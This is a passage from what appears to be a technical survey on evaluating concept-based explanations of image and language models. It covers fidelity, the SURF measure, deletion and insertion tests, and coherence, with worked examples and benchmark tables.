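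Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still name the wrong feature. Their proof uses two input features that are always equal, one that users would accept and one that they would object to. The model outputs "yes" when the objectionable feature is zero or more, and the explanation outputs "yes" when the acceptable feature is zero or more. Because the features are always equal, the two outputs always match and fidelity is perfect.

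Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved a version with errors. Let $\epsilon_E$ be the error of the best explanation with no restrictions. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the error of the best model that imitates the original without the objectionable features, and let $\epsilon_A$ be the fidelity lost by also keeping those features out of the explanation of that imitation. If a user accepts any explanation whose error is at most $\epsilon_+$, a misleading one exists whenever

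$$\epsilon_E + 2\epsilon_R + \epsilon_A \le \epsilon_+ .$$

If each of the three errors is 1%, the left side is 4%, and a user who accepts 95% fidelity can get a misleading explanation.

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations mislead people, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a set of if-then rules that did the opposite, and three explanations that imitated it. Forty-one of the students saw either the rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

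| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail terms and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail terms and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

The fidelities are too close to account for the differences in trust. Each group had only about ten students, and the explanations used tabular features instead of concepts from a network. Lakkaraju and Bastani also set out to mislead. But a method that optimizes only for fidelity would have little basis for choosing the honest explanation, which scored less than two points higher.

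Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, proved a general result about the beach cows. Suppose that an explanation and the true model have average losses within $\varepsilon_0$ of each other on ordinary data, but there is a region where the explanation's loss is higher by $\delta$ on average. If an evaluator replaces a share $\lambda$ of the data with cases from that region, the explanation's loss exceeds the model's by at least $\lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$. In the cattle example, with the network as the true model, the ordinary gap is 0.02 and the surrogate is wrong on every beach cow, so $\delta = 1$. Replacing 27% of the photographs with beach cows then guarantees a gap of at least 0.25. (The actual gap would be about 0.28, because the other 73% also contain a few beach cows.)

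So a small change in the data is enough to expose the error, but the evaluator has to know which change to make. For concepts, an obvious place to start is with photographs that contain the concept without the things that usually appear with it.

*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) argues that concepts taken from a network's own activations can also accompany a prediction without affecting it. The paper compares this to hot weather, which raises both ice cream sales and sunburn although neither causes the other. Similarly, an input can produce some activations that affect the prediction and others that merely occur alongside them, and a method that only searches for patterns will pick up both. In the paper's experiments on the language models BERT and T5, switching off a discovered concept often barely changed the prediction.

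Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, also found the problem in image classifiers, using 148 object concepts and the activations of a ResNet-50. For "horse", they trained a linear separator on 50 images with a horse and 50 without. They then collected 50 images that the separator had wrongly classified as showing a horse, and trained a second separator with those images labeled as horses.

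The second separator was trained without any images of the concept, yet it classified new images correctly 74% of the time on average, compared with 81% for the normal separator and 50% for guessing. The two concept directions had a cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of only 0.44. Some of the overlap between the two separators comes from the design, since the first was used to choose the images for the second. Even so, much of the accuracy of a direction labelled "horse" can come from fields and fences.

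### When other images would give another explanation

Explanations that use a fixed list of concepts also depend on the probe data, the images in which people have labelled those concepts. Ramaswamy and Kim's group used the same method to explain a scene classifier twice, first with the ADE20k image collection and then with Pascal. With ADE20k, the top concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road.

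Other methods also gave different results on the two image collections, Pascal and ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 of the network's neurons with the concepts each responds to, and 60 got very different labels from the two collections. The concept directions learned from the two had a cosine similarity below 0.1 on average, although each picked out its concept well in its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is that concepts appear more often in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones, and "dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" only with Pascal.

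Both explanations could have high fidelity on new images from their own collections, and a reader could not tell from either score that the other explanation existed. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the images the network was trained on. Schmalwasser and colleagues check the resemblance by training a classifier to distinguish the probe images from the task's images, using the network's activations. The more easily the classifier can do this, the less the concepts should carry over to the task. On their synthetic images, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the concepts' actual errors, and it needs no concept labels for the task's images.

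### SURF

Kumar and Ahuja designed Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF) to address the first three of these problems: scores that come from the surrogate rather than the explanation, importances that go unused, and tests on only one class. They require the surrogate to be as simple as possible, because it represents what a reader has to do. It should also use every part of the explanation, including the importances, since an error in an unused part cannot affect the score. The distance should cover all the classes, not only the top or true one.

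Their surrogate starts from the network's last layer. Let $h$ be the activations for an image, averaged over positions, and let $f_i$ be the final layer's weights for class $i$. Leaving out the constant, the class's logit is

$$y_i = h^\top f_i = \lVert f_i \rVert \times \left(h^\top \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert}\right).$$

The part in brackets measures how far the activations point along the direction of the class's weights, so it has the form of a concept score. The length $\lVert f_i \rVert$ multiplies it, as an importance would. A linear last layer is therefore already an explanation with one concept per class. SURF keeps this form but puts in the scores $s_{i,k}$ and importances $\alpha_{i,k}$ of the explanation under test:

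$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{i,k}\, s_{i,k} .$$

This is the reader's weighted sum, with nothing to train and, with one concept for each class, about 200 arithmetic operations.

SURF has two error measures. With $N$ images, $C$ classes, and $p_i$ and $\hat p_i$ for the probabilities after the softmax, they are

$$\text{logit error} = \frac{1}{NC}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |y_i - \hat y_i|, \qquad \text{probability error} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{C} |p_i - \hat p_i| .$$

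The probability error is the share of the surrogate's probability that falls on the wrong labels. It runs from 0 to 1, and Kumar and Ahuja call it an Earth Mover's Distance. They use it alongside the logit error because each has a weakness. Logits have no fixed scale, so a logit error of 3 is hard to interpret, and with 1,000 classes the predicted class hardly affects the average. The probability error is easy to interpret, but the softmax shrinks small differences between unlikely classes to almost nothing.

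In the wolf example, the logit error is 5 and the probability error is 0.38, so SURF detects the toaster. The errors for the four explanations in the worked example, with the rival class included, are as follows.

| | Logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| A (close) | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| B (half scale) | 1.75 | 0.51 |
| C (constant) | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| D (reversed) | 2.00 | 0.55 |

SURF ranks the constant explanation above the half-scale one, as the relative error did. It penalizes B's missing factor of two because a reader who adds up B's contributions gets the wrong number.

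### The randomisation check

No one knows the true faithfulness of an explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations whose ranking by faithfulness they knew in advance. They used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Caltech-101, a set of photographs of 101 kinds of object. Their "perfect" explanation takes its directions and importances from the last layer's weights, as in the formula above. The second version keeps the directions but draws the importances at random between 0 and 1, and the third makes the directions random as well. A sound measure should give the first version a perfect score and the others worse scores as the randomness grows. The results are averages over 10 random seeds.

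| | Perfect | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE's surrogate, label agreement | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| Learned decoder, label agreement | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |
| SURF, label agreement | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
| SURF, probability error | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| SURF, logit error | 0.00 | 2.70 | 3.17 |

ICE's measure gives random importances a perfect score because its surrogate doesn't use them. The learned decoder scores lowest with the perfect explanation and almost perfectly with meaningless concepts, even though its logits are then off by 168 on average. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the same decoder to minimise the logit error instead, it agreed with the network on about 6% of images in all three versions.

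For each class, however, the decoder in this check has to rebuild all 2,048 activations from that class's single concept score, whereas Yeh and colleagues' decoder receives all the concept scores together. The 9.0% is probably due more to this set-up than to a flaw in the idea of completeness.

SURF's own results show how uninformative label agreement can be. With random importances, the surrogate still picks the network's label 97.5% of the time, even though it puts 86% of its probability on the wrong labels. The right class's concept score is usually so much higher than the others that multiplying the scores by random importances seldom changes which class comes first.

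The random importances are also too small, which exaggerates the effect. The relative error on the true class was 0.83, so its logit was roughly a sixth of the correct size. Logits that small are close together, so the softmax spreads the probability thinly over all 101 classes. The probability error of 0.862 therefore reflects the wrong scale as well as the wrong ranking.

### The benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per class. CDISCO finds concepts by singular value decomposition, which is related to principal component analysis. MCD and its variant HU-MCD represent each concept as a small subspace spanned by several directions. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild activations from a few concepts at a time, chosen from a large set, which here has 505 concepts shared by all classes. The last row repeats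 the fully random explanation from the check.

| Method | Label agreement | Probability error | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 |
| Everything random | 1.3% | 0.883 | 3.17 |

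ICE and the sparse autoencoder have nearly the same label agreement, and ICE's is almost perfect. But ICE misplaces 63% of its probability, while the autoencoder misplaces 20%. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that no existing method is faithful to the network. Four of the seven methods had a larger logit error than random concepts.

The ranking changed with the task and the network. For predicting face attributes, MCD matched the network's answers 96.6% of the time and the sparse autoencoder 81.9%. For estimating age, the autoencoder's estimates differed from the network's by 3.67 years on average, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. The network's own estimates were 5.14 years from the true ages. On another image classifier, InceptionV3, ICE's label agreement fell to 50.3%.

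Zhang and colleagues had found that fidelity rose with the number of concepts, but under SURF, adding concepts improved the scores of ICE, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO only slightly or made them worse. The scores of MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, and Kumar and Ahuja suggest using the number of concepts at which this happens.

They give two reasons for the poor results. First, most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, so the "Chihuahua" concepts fit badly when the image shows a teapot. SURF still requires a "Chihuahua" logit for the teapot, and these concepts predict it poorly. This problem is worse for ICE and CRAFT, where the step from activations to concept scores is not linear. Second, most methods don't require their concepts to add up to the logits. ICE, MCD and HU-MCD meet this requirement only by counting a leftover part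 of the activations, which has no meaning to people and so can't appear in the explanation.

The sparse autoencoder's lead fits the first reason, because the autoencoder learned its concepts from images of every class. But ConceptSHAP also learned its concepts across classes and did no better than random, so learning from all the images isn't enough.

I would add a third reason that concerns the measure more than the methods.

 

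CRAFT's importances are shares of the output's variation, which lie between 0 and 1. Fel and colleagues did not intend them as weights for turning concept scores into logits. SURF uses them that way, and the logits come out far too small. CRAFT's figures fit this account. It picks the right label 90.6% of the time, so its concepts do distinguish the classes, but its probability error is almost the same as that of the random explanation, whose probabilities are nearly uniform. Multiplying all of CRAFT's scores by one well-chosen number might lower its error a good deal, but SURF doesn't allow this because the number would be a learned parameter. The low score is a fair judgement of the displayed explanation, since a reader can't get from CRAFT's importances to the prediction, but it is a less fair judgement of the concepts.

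### What SURF itself can miss

SURF gives the "grass" explanation of the cattle network a logit error of 0.08 and a probability error of 0.02, which would put the explanation far ahead of every method in the benchmark. SURF's surrogate uses the importances and its distances cover every class, but neither feature reveals that the explanation is wrong when the test photographs almost never show a cow without grass. Detecting this requires different photographs, or a test that removes a concept and checks how the output changes.

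SURF's success in the randomisation check is also partly guaranteed by its design. The "perfect" explanation is the last layer rewritten as concepts, and SURF's surrogate is the formula for that layer, so SURF could not have failed the first step. ICE's measure also passed that step, and it also gave a poor score when everything was random. The two measures differ only when just the importances are random, and Kumar and Ahuja's requirement that a surrogate use the importances determines that result in advance. The check shows that SURF does what they designed it to do, but it is weaker evidence that their requirements are the right ones.

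The "perfect" explanation would also be useless to a person. Its only concept for "Chihuahua" is the direction the network uses for "Chihuahua", so it just restates the network's prediction. Kumar and Ahuja accept that SURF doesn't measure interpretability and recommend reporting the two together.

The right measure depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In the worked example, explanations B and D have a completeness error of zero, yet SURF ranks both below the constant C. These results don't conflict, because completeness and ICE's fidelity test whether the concepts hold the information that the prediction needs, while SURF tests whether a reader can get the prediction from what the explanation displays. A developer who suspects that a list of concepts has left something out needs completeness or ICE's fidelity, but SURF is the better choice for someone who has to rely on the importances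 as printed.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, make a similar argument about explanations of single predictions. They prove that any two of three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures evaluate a set of words given as the reason for a prediction. Sufficiency tests whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept, and comprehensiveness tests whether it changes when they are removed. If a film review contains both "terrible" and "awful", and either word is enough for a negative prediction, then "terrible" alone does well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

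Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "faithful" doesn't settle how to interpret an explanation, which comparisons are relevant to that interpretation, or how to combine the results. An evaluator has to justify these choices by how people will use the explanation. SURF's three requirements are choices of this kind, and they are easiest to defend when readers will see only the concepts and their importances.

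SURF also works only on the last layer, because its surrogate requires the mapping from activations to logits to be linear. An explanation is least needed there, since anyone can read the weights of a linear layer directly.

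## Deleting and inserting concepts to test whether the model uses them

The "grass" explanation of the cattle network matched the network's label on 98 of 100 photographs, although the network does not use grass. Painting over the grass would reveal the error, because the network's cattle logit would stay at 10, while the explanation implies that it should fall to 2. A deletion test makes a similar comparison for every concept in an explanation.

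The evaluator ranks the concepts by importance, removes the top one, reruns the classifier and records the output, then keeps removing concepts in order and rerunning the classifier until none remain. If the ranking is right, the output drops steeply at first and then levels off. An insertion test starts from an empty image, or from activations set to zero, and adds the concepts back in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise steeply. The area under the curve of recorded outputs summarises each test in one number. A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion, but some papers report the area above the deletion curve so that higher is better for both.

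Deletion tests whether concepts are necessary, meaning that the prediction fails without them. Insertion tests whether they are sufficient, meaning that the prediction holds when only they are present. Fidelity tests neither, because the evaluator only compares outputs on unmodified images.

A concept can be sufficient for a prediction without being necessary, like "terrible" in Shanklin and colleagues' film review example. When "terrible" is deleted, the deletion curve stays flat until "awful" is deleted too. So if deleting a concept has no effect at first, that doesn't prove the network ignored it.

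### Two rankings of the same four concepts

In the worked example, the model gave the first image a logit of 10 for the target class and 5.5 for the rival class. Suppose that four concepts make up the 10, with "ears" contributing 5, "snout" 3, "fur" 1 and "grass" 1. Suppose also that the final layer adds no constant and that the rival's logit stays at 5.5 throughout. One explanation ranks the concepts in the order listed, and another ranks them in reverse.

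| Concepts deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good ranking (ears first) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Bad ranking (grass first) | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.675 |

We compute the area by averaging each pair of neighbouring values, averaging the four results, and dividing by the starting value of 10. For the good ranking, the four averages are 7.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5. Their mean is 3.25, so the area is 0.325. Random orders would average 0.5, so the bad ranking is worse than chance. Both explanations contain the same concepts with the same scores, so ICE's surrogate returns 10 for either one and they have the same fidelity.

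The insertion curve for the good ranking runs 0, 5, 8, 9, 10 and has an area of 0.675. The insertion and deletion areas add up to 1, as they always do when the classifier is linear with no constant term, because inserting a concept adds exactly what deleting it removes. Deletion and insertion give different information when the evaluator looks at the label. Deleting "ears" leaves a logit of 5, which is below 5.5, so the label changes and "ears" is necessary. Inserting "ears" alone also gives 5, so it isn't sufficient, but inserting "ears" and "snout" together gives 8, which is enough.

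With a linear classifier, an evaluator can compute the correct order for deleting concepts by multiplying each concept's importance by its score. A deletion test at the last layer therefore only checks whether a ranking agrees with these products. Deleting concepts at an earlier layer is more informative because the evaluator can't calculate the effect directly from the weights.

### Where to remove a concept

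Kumar and Ahuja compared the six deletion tests that came with five explanation methods. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) used a seventh design in *FACE* to evaluate the method of the same name.

| Test | Place of removal | Replacement | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Grey | Accuracy on the class |
| MCD | Pixels | Inpainting (a fill based on the surroundings) | Accuracy on the class |
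| HU-MCD | Pixels | A mask that the network skips | Accuracy on the class |
| CDISCO, first test | Pixels | Grey | Number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
| CDISCO, second test | Weights | Zero | Accuracy on the class |
| CRAFT | Concept scores | Zero | Class logit |
| FACE | Concept scores | Zero | Accuracy on the class |

ACE cuts images into segments at several scales and clusters the segments by their activations, so an evaluator can delete a concept by painting its segments grey. Matrix factorisation methods give each concept a score at every position, so an evaluator can delete a concept by setting its scores to zero, multiplying the remaining scores by their concept directions, and feeding the result to the classifier.

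Removing a concept's pixels tests whether the thing in the picture matters to the model, while removing its score tests whether the direction matters, whatever people call it. Suppose cattle and grass appear together so often that the factorisation merges them into one direction, and a person who looks at the highlighted patches labels it "grass". Setting that score to zero would destroy the cattle prediction, so the label would pass the test even though it is wrong.

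This problem also occurs with real explanations. For a network that recognises grey hair, the top concept looked like hair in CRAFT's explanation, the forehead in ICE's and other facial features in FACE's. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the network relies on facial features. Their test removes concept scores, so it supports the claim that the direction is important but doesn't show that the direction represents faces. Covering the hair and then the face in the photographs would test this more directly.

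### CRAFT and the choice of importance

Fel and colleagues used deletion and insertion to compare two ways of ranking CRAFT's concepts. The first, TCAV, measures how the class logit responds to a small step along the concept direction. The second, the Sobol index, is CRAFT's own measure of importance. It is each concept's share of the variation in the class logit when the concept scores are multiplied by random numbers between 0 and 1.

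On more than 100,000 images, the Sobol ranking gave steeper deletion and insertion curves than the TCAV ranking. The result also held when non-negative factorisation was replaced with three other ways of decomposing the activations, including principal component analysis.

The Sobol ranking had an advantage in this comparison because its importance measure closely resembles the test. Both shrink concept scores and measure the effect on the logit, whereas TCAV considers only tiny changes. The experiment is good evidence that Sobol indices predict the effect of removing a CRAFT concept, but weaker evidence that they capture how much the network relies on the concept in ordinary images, where scores seldom drop to zero one at a time.

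### FACE's deletion, insertion and sparsity scores

FACE uses the same factorisation as ICE and CRAFT, but its search for concepts also penalises differences between the probabilities the network predicts from the original activations and from the rebuilt ones. It measures these differences with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The penalty is meant to stop the factorisation from discarding information the classifier needs.

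Bhusal and colleagues measured deletion by the loss of accuracy. With $r$ concepts and $\text{Acc}_k$ for the accuracy after deleting the top $k$, their score is

$$\text{C-Del} = \frac{1}{r+1}\sum_{k=1}^{r}\big(\text{Acc}_0 - \text{Acc}_k\big).$$

In the four-concept example, the model stops predicting the right label after one deletion under the good ranking, which scores 4/5 = 0.8, and after three under the bad ranking, which scores 2/5 = 0.4. The highest possible score with $r$ concepts is $r/(r+1)$, which is 0.8 for four concepts and 0.96 for the 25 that Bhusal and colleagues used. Their insertion score is the area under the model's accuracy curve as they add the concepts back.

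They also computed a Gini index, which measures how unevenly an explanation spreads importance over its concepts. With the importances $I_1 \le \dots \le I_n$ in ascending order,

$$\text{C-Gini} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}(2i-n-1)\,I_i}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i}.$$

The index is 0 when all the importances are equal. If they are 1, 1, 3 and 5, it is (−3 − 1 + 3 + 15)/40 = 0.35. Bhusal and colleagues treat a higher index as better, because an explanation with a few dominant concepts is easier to follow.

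They tested the methods on images the network classified correctly. The scores for a ResNet-34 on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes were as follows.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.429 |
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.537 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.895 |

FACE also came first on a second network and on two other image collections. Here the three factorisation methods scored almost the same on insertion but very differently on deletion. ACE did worst on insertion but slightly better than ICE on deletion, so the two tests can rank methods differently.

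These scores can depend on more than the ranking of concepts. The deletion score measures how far accuracy drops from $\text{Acc}_0$, the accuracy when the activations are rebuilt from all the concepts. For the class "train" in the COCO image collection, CRAFT's rebuilt activations gave only 40% accuracy, so CRAFT could not have scored above 0.385 even with a perfect ranking. FACE's penalty helps keep $\text{Acc}_0$ high, which raises the highest deletion score FACE can reach.

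The number of classes also matters. On CelebA, a collection of face photographs, Bhusal and colleagues used only four classes, and FACE's deletion score fell to 0.635. They suggest that a network with so few classes needs fewer features. A simpler reason may be that a network with all its concept scores at zero gives every image the same label, which is right for one of the four classes.

The starting point of the search had the largest effect. For the class "golf", FACE's deletion score was 0.92 when the search started from a structured first guess and 0.39 when it started from random numbers. That difference is larger than the one between FACE and ICE in the table.

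It isn't clear how much of FACE's lead comes from the KL penalty. In one sweep on ImageNet, the average divergence was 0.302 at every penalty strength from $10^{-25}$ to $10^{-5}$, and higher at most of the stronger settings. Bhusal and colleagues used $10^{-5}$ on ImageNet when they varied the number of concepts. But when they replaced the KL penalty with a squared error on the logits, the deletion score fell from 0.891 to 0.824, so the form of the penalty mattered in that experiment.

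A high Gini index also makes deletion scores harder to interpret. On COCO, FACE's index for the ResNet-34 was 0.947, close to the maximum of 0.96 for 25 concepts. An index that high requires a single concept to hold at least 84% of the total importance on average. If that concept dominates the prediction, deleting it destroys the prediction and inserting it restores most of it, so both scores are good. Kumar and Ahuja's "perfect" explanation, whose only concept is the network's own "Chihuahua" direction, would get the best possible score on both tests, but a reader would learn nothing from it.

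### Comparing with random removal

Removing any concept may lower a network's accuracy, so a drop means little unless it is compared with the effect of removing concepts at random. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026) included that control in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model predicts an image's class by scoring the image and each class name on the same thousands of named concepts, multiplying the two scores for each concept, and adding the five largest products.

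For each image, they kept only the few concepts that contributed most (the sufficiency test) or removed only those concepts (the comprehensiveness test). They repeated both tests with the same number of concepts drawn at random from those that contributed positively. Before any removal, the model's accuracy on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images was 81.7%.

| Number of concepts | Keep the top ones | Keep random ones | Remove the top ones | Remove random ones |
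|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 18.3% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| 2 | 70.7% | 36.2% | 31.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 54.9% | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 76.4% | 3.9% | 22.1% |

Removing the top three concepts lowered accuracy by 69 points, but removing three random ones lowered it by 34, so only about half of the drop is evidence for the ranking. Shi and colleagues explain that each prediction depends on roughly ten concepts, so a random draw often includes important ones. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing the top three cut accuracy from 76.5% to 7.6%, and removing three at random cut it to 27.2%.

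The results for five concepts are weaker evidence than they seem. The model adds up only five products by design, so keeping the top five preserves its accuracy, as expected. The one- and two-concept rows are better evidence, because there the ranking must put the strongest of the concepts in use first.

### Removing concepts from language models

A concept such as "computer networks" can be present in many words of a text at once, and text has no pixels to paint over. Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, therefore change the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes for a word at a given layer. They treat a concept as any function $a(h)$ that scores a hidden state $h$, and they define two ways to change that state.

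The first adds a tiny amount of the concept. Among all changes of a fixed small size, it is the one that raises the score most. The second, ablation, finds the hidden state closest to the original whose score is zero. If the score is a weighted sum, $a(h) = v^\top h$, both have simple solutions:

$$h_{\text{add}} = h + \epsilon v, \qquad h_{\text{ablate}} = h - \frac{v^\top h}{v^\top v}\,v.$$

For example, if the hidden state is $h = (3, 4)$ and the concept direction is $v = (1, 1)$, the score $v^\top h$ is 7 and $v^\top v$ is 2. Ablation therefore subtracts 7/2 = 3.5 from each number and leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which has a score of zero. The part of the hidden state at right angles to $v$ stays the same.

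Li and colleagues then compare the model's output before and after the change, using the training loss, the KL divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities, the logit of the word the model predicted, or the logit of the correct word. The two changes and four comparisons give eight possible measures, but they dropped one that was too slow to compute.

They also checked whether the measures were reliable. For example, they computed each measure twice for the same concepts and correlated the results, where 0.9 is the usual minimum. The change in training loss after a small addition was not reliable enough. A reliable measure gives similar scores each time, but those scores could still be wrong, so Li and colleagues test validity separately.

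In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) apply the ablation formula to concepts they find by grouping hidden states. They remove the direction of the group to which a text's final representation belongs and measure the change in the model's confidence. On news articles, the change was 0.726 for RoBERTa, which was fine-tuned for the task. It was 0.195 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.028 for Llama-2-7B, two general-purpose models that were given the task in a prompt.

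Two other ways of grouping the hidden states gave 0.718 and 0.722 for RoBERTa, and 0.010 and 0.026 for Llama, so the choice of model made far more difference than the choice of method. The Llama changes are so small that they are hard to interpret without knowing how much removing a random direction would change the confidence. They fit the earlier finding on BERT and T5 that switching off a discovered concept often barely changes the prediction.

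### Two objections

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests for two reasons. The first is that it is unclear how to delete a concept. The replacement value has to remove the concept entirely without changing any other concept, and research on heatmaps has found that the usual choices don't guarantee this. For example, a network may respond to the colour grey, and a grey patch in the shape of a dog still shows the dog's outline.

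Zero is just as doubtful a choice for many concept scores. Suppose that ordinary text scores about 5 on some direction in a language model, and text about computer networks scores 8. A score of about 5 then means that the concept is absent, and ablation pushes the score far below that, to zero. With non-negative factorisation, zero is a more natural value, because each patch is a sum of concepts and a score of zero means that the concept adds nothing. Even so, two concept directions may overlap, and deleting "ears" then leaves behind any part of the ears that the "fur" direction also captures.

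The second objection is that removal can produce images or activations unlike any that occurred in training. The network's behaviour on them is unpredictable, so accuracy may collapse because the input is strange rather than because the concept is missing. This behaviour can also be manipulated. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which researchers altered a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, and so hid its dependence on undesirable features from explanation methods that use such inputs.

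Shi and colleagues' other experiments show how much the size of a change matters. Modestly raising the scores of the concepts labelled as present in each ImageNet image lifted accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%, but a rise four times as large lowered it to 77.3%. Replacing all the scores with yes-or-no labels cut accuracy to 49.4%, even though the labels came from an object detector and were mostly right about the concepts they marked as present. Shi and colleagues attribute this fall partly to the labels differing from the scores the model normally receives, and partly to concepts the detector had missed.

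Kumar and Ahuja extend the second objection to removals from concept scores and weights. The objection is weaker when only a linear layer follows the removal, because deleting a concept then lowers the logit by exactly that concept's contribution, however unusual the resulting activations are. It is strongest for removals from pixels, because the altered image passes through the whole network.

### Better ways to remove a concept

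One remedy is to replace the concept with something realistic. In principle, an evaluator would average the network's output over everything that could plausibly have been in the concept's place, but Kumar and Ahuja note that this takes a lot of computation and an accurate model of the data. MCD's inpainting approximates this average with less computation. Grobrügge and colleagues, who developed HU-MCD, warn that inpainting and generative models may also restore the hidden information, because a plausible replacement for a hidden dog's face is another dog's face.

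HU-MCD uses masking instead. The network receives the image with a mask that marks which pixels to ignore, and the mask passes through the layers alongside the activations. At each layer, the method discards any value that depends only on ignored pixels, so no fill colour enters the computation. The edges of the mask are harder to handle because a filter there covers both ignored and visible pixels. The original masking technique pads the edge with averages of neighbouring visible pixels, but this can blur away the shape of a small object such as a car tyre.

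Grobrügge and colleagues therefore apply the first layer to the unmasked image and start masking after that layer. This gives the network a narrow band of context around each segment. For segments covering more than a quarter of the image, they shrink the visible area slightly so that a large background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object it surrounds. They call this strategy pragmatic but not flawless.

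Random-removal controls instead leave the strange inputs in place and measure their effect. If accuracy fell only because the inputs were strange, removing random concepts would lower it as much as removing the top ones. The control is fair only when the random removals are the same size as the others, so comparing the removal of an "ears" patch with that of a random patch ten times its size would not be useful.

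### When deletion and SURF disagree

A deletion test uses only the order of the importances. Halving all four importances in the "ears" example leaves the order unchanged, so the deletion curve stays the same. But SURF's surrogate, which adds up the contributions, would then return 5 instead of 10 and give the image the rival's label. Explanation B in the worked example had the same fault. This fault matters to a reader who wants to reconstruct the prediction, but not to a developer who only needs to know which concept to investigate first.

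Deletion and insertion have also given different results for real methods. Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with MCD, ACE and a random order on 500 images from ten ImageNet classes, using a ResNet-50. They plotted accuracy against the fraction of pixels removed, so a method couldn't score better just by having larger concepts. HU-MCD did best on deletion. On insertion, which starts from a fully masked image, ACE was close to random, and HU-MCD was better than MCD at some points and about equal at others.

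In Kumar and Ahuja's benchmark, too, HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD when each class had five concepts. As they added concepts, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD under SURF.

The reversal has several possible causes. Grobrügge and colleagues ranked the concepts separately for each image, by local importance, and recorded only whether the predicted label was right, whereas SURF uses class-level importances and compares the logits of every class. Their test also covered the whole network, from pixels to label, while SURF covers only the last layer. Finally, they ran ACE and MCD with those methods' original settings, so some of HU-MCD's lead on deletion may come from cleaner removal rather than better concepts. Running all the methods with the same masking would show how much.

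## Coherence between the explanation's predictions and the model's

Coherence measures whether the explanation's predictions rise and fall with the model's across the same images. Like fidelity, it uses unaltered images, whereas deletion tests alter an image or its activations and record the effect on the output. Fidelity can miss whether the predictions vary together, which is why the constant explanation C scored better on fidelity than the half-scale explanation B in the worked example.

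Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Coherentice*, added a coherence measure to ICE and argued that accurate concepts are meaningful only when they are consistently accurate. They then built the measure into TraNCE (2025), which works much like ICE but trains a variational autoencoder instead of factorising a table of activations. The autoencoder is a small neural network that compresses the activations into a few numbers and rebuilds them. Kumar and Ahuja divide a measure into a surrogate and a distance, and coherence replaces only the distance.

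Akpudo and colleagues base their case against fidelity partly on research on forecasting, where percentage errors are known to be unreliable with little data, with zeros and with outliers. These objections mostly apply to averages of each item's percentage error. The formula in ICE and in the TraNCE paper adds up all the errors before dividing, so one image with a score near zero cannot dominate the result. Akpudo and colleagues also object that fidelity measures how accurate an explanation is but not whether it is consistent with the model's predictions, and C's high fidelity shows that they are right about this.

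### Building the formula

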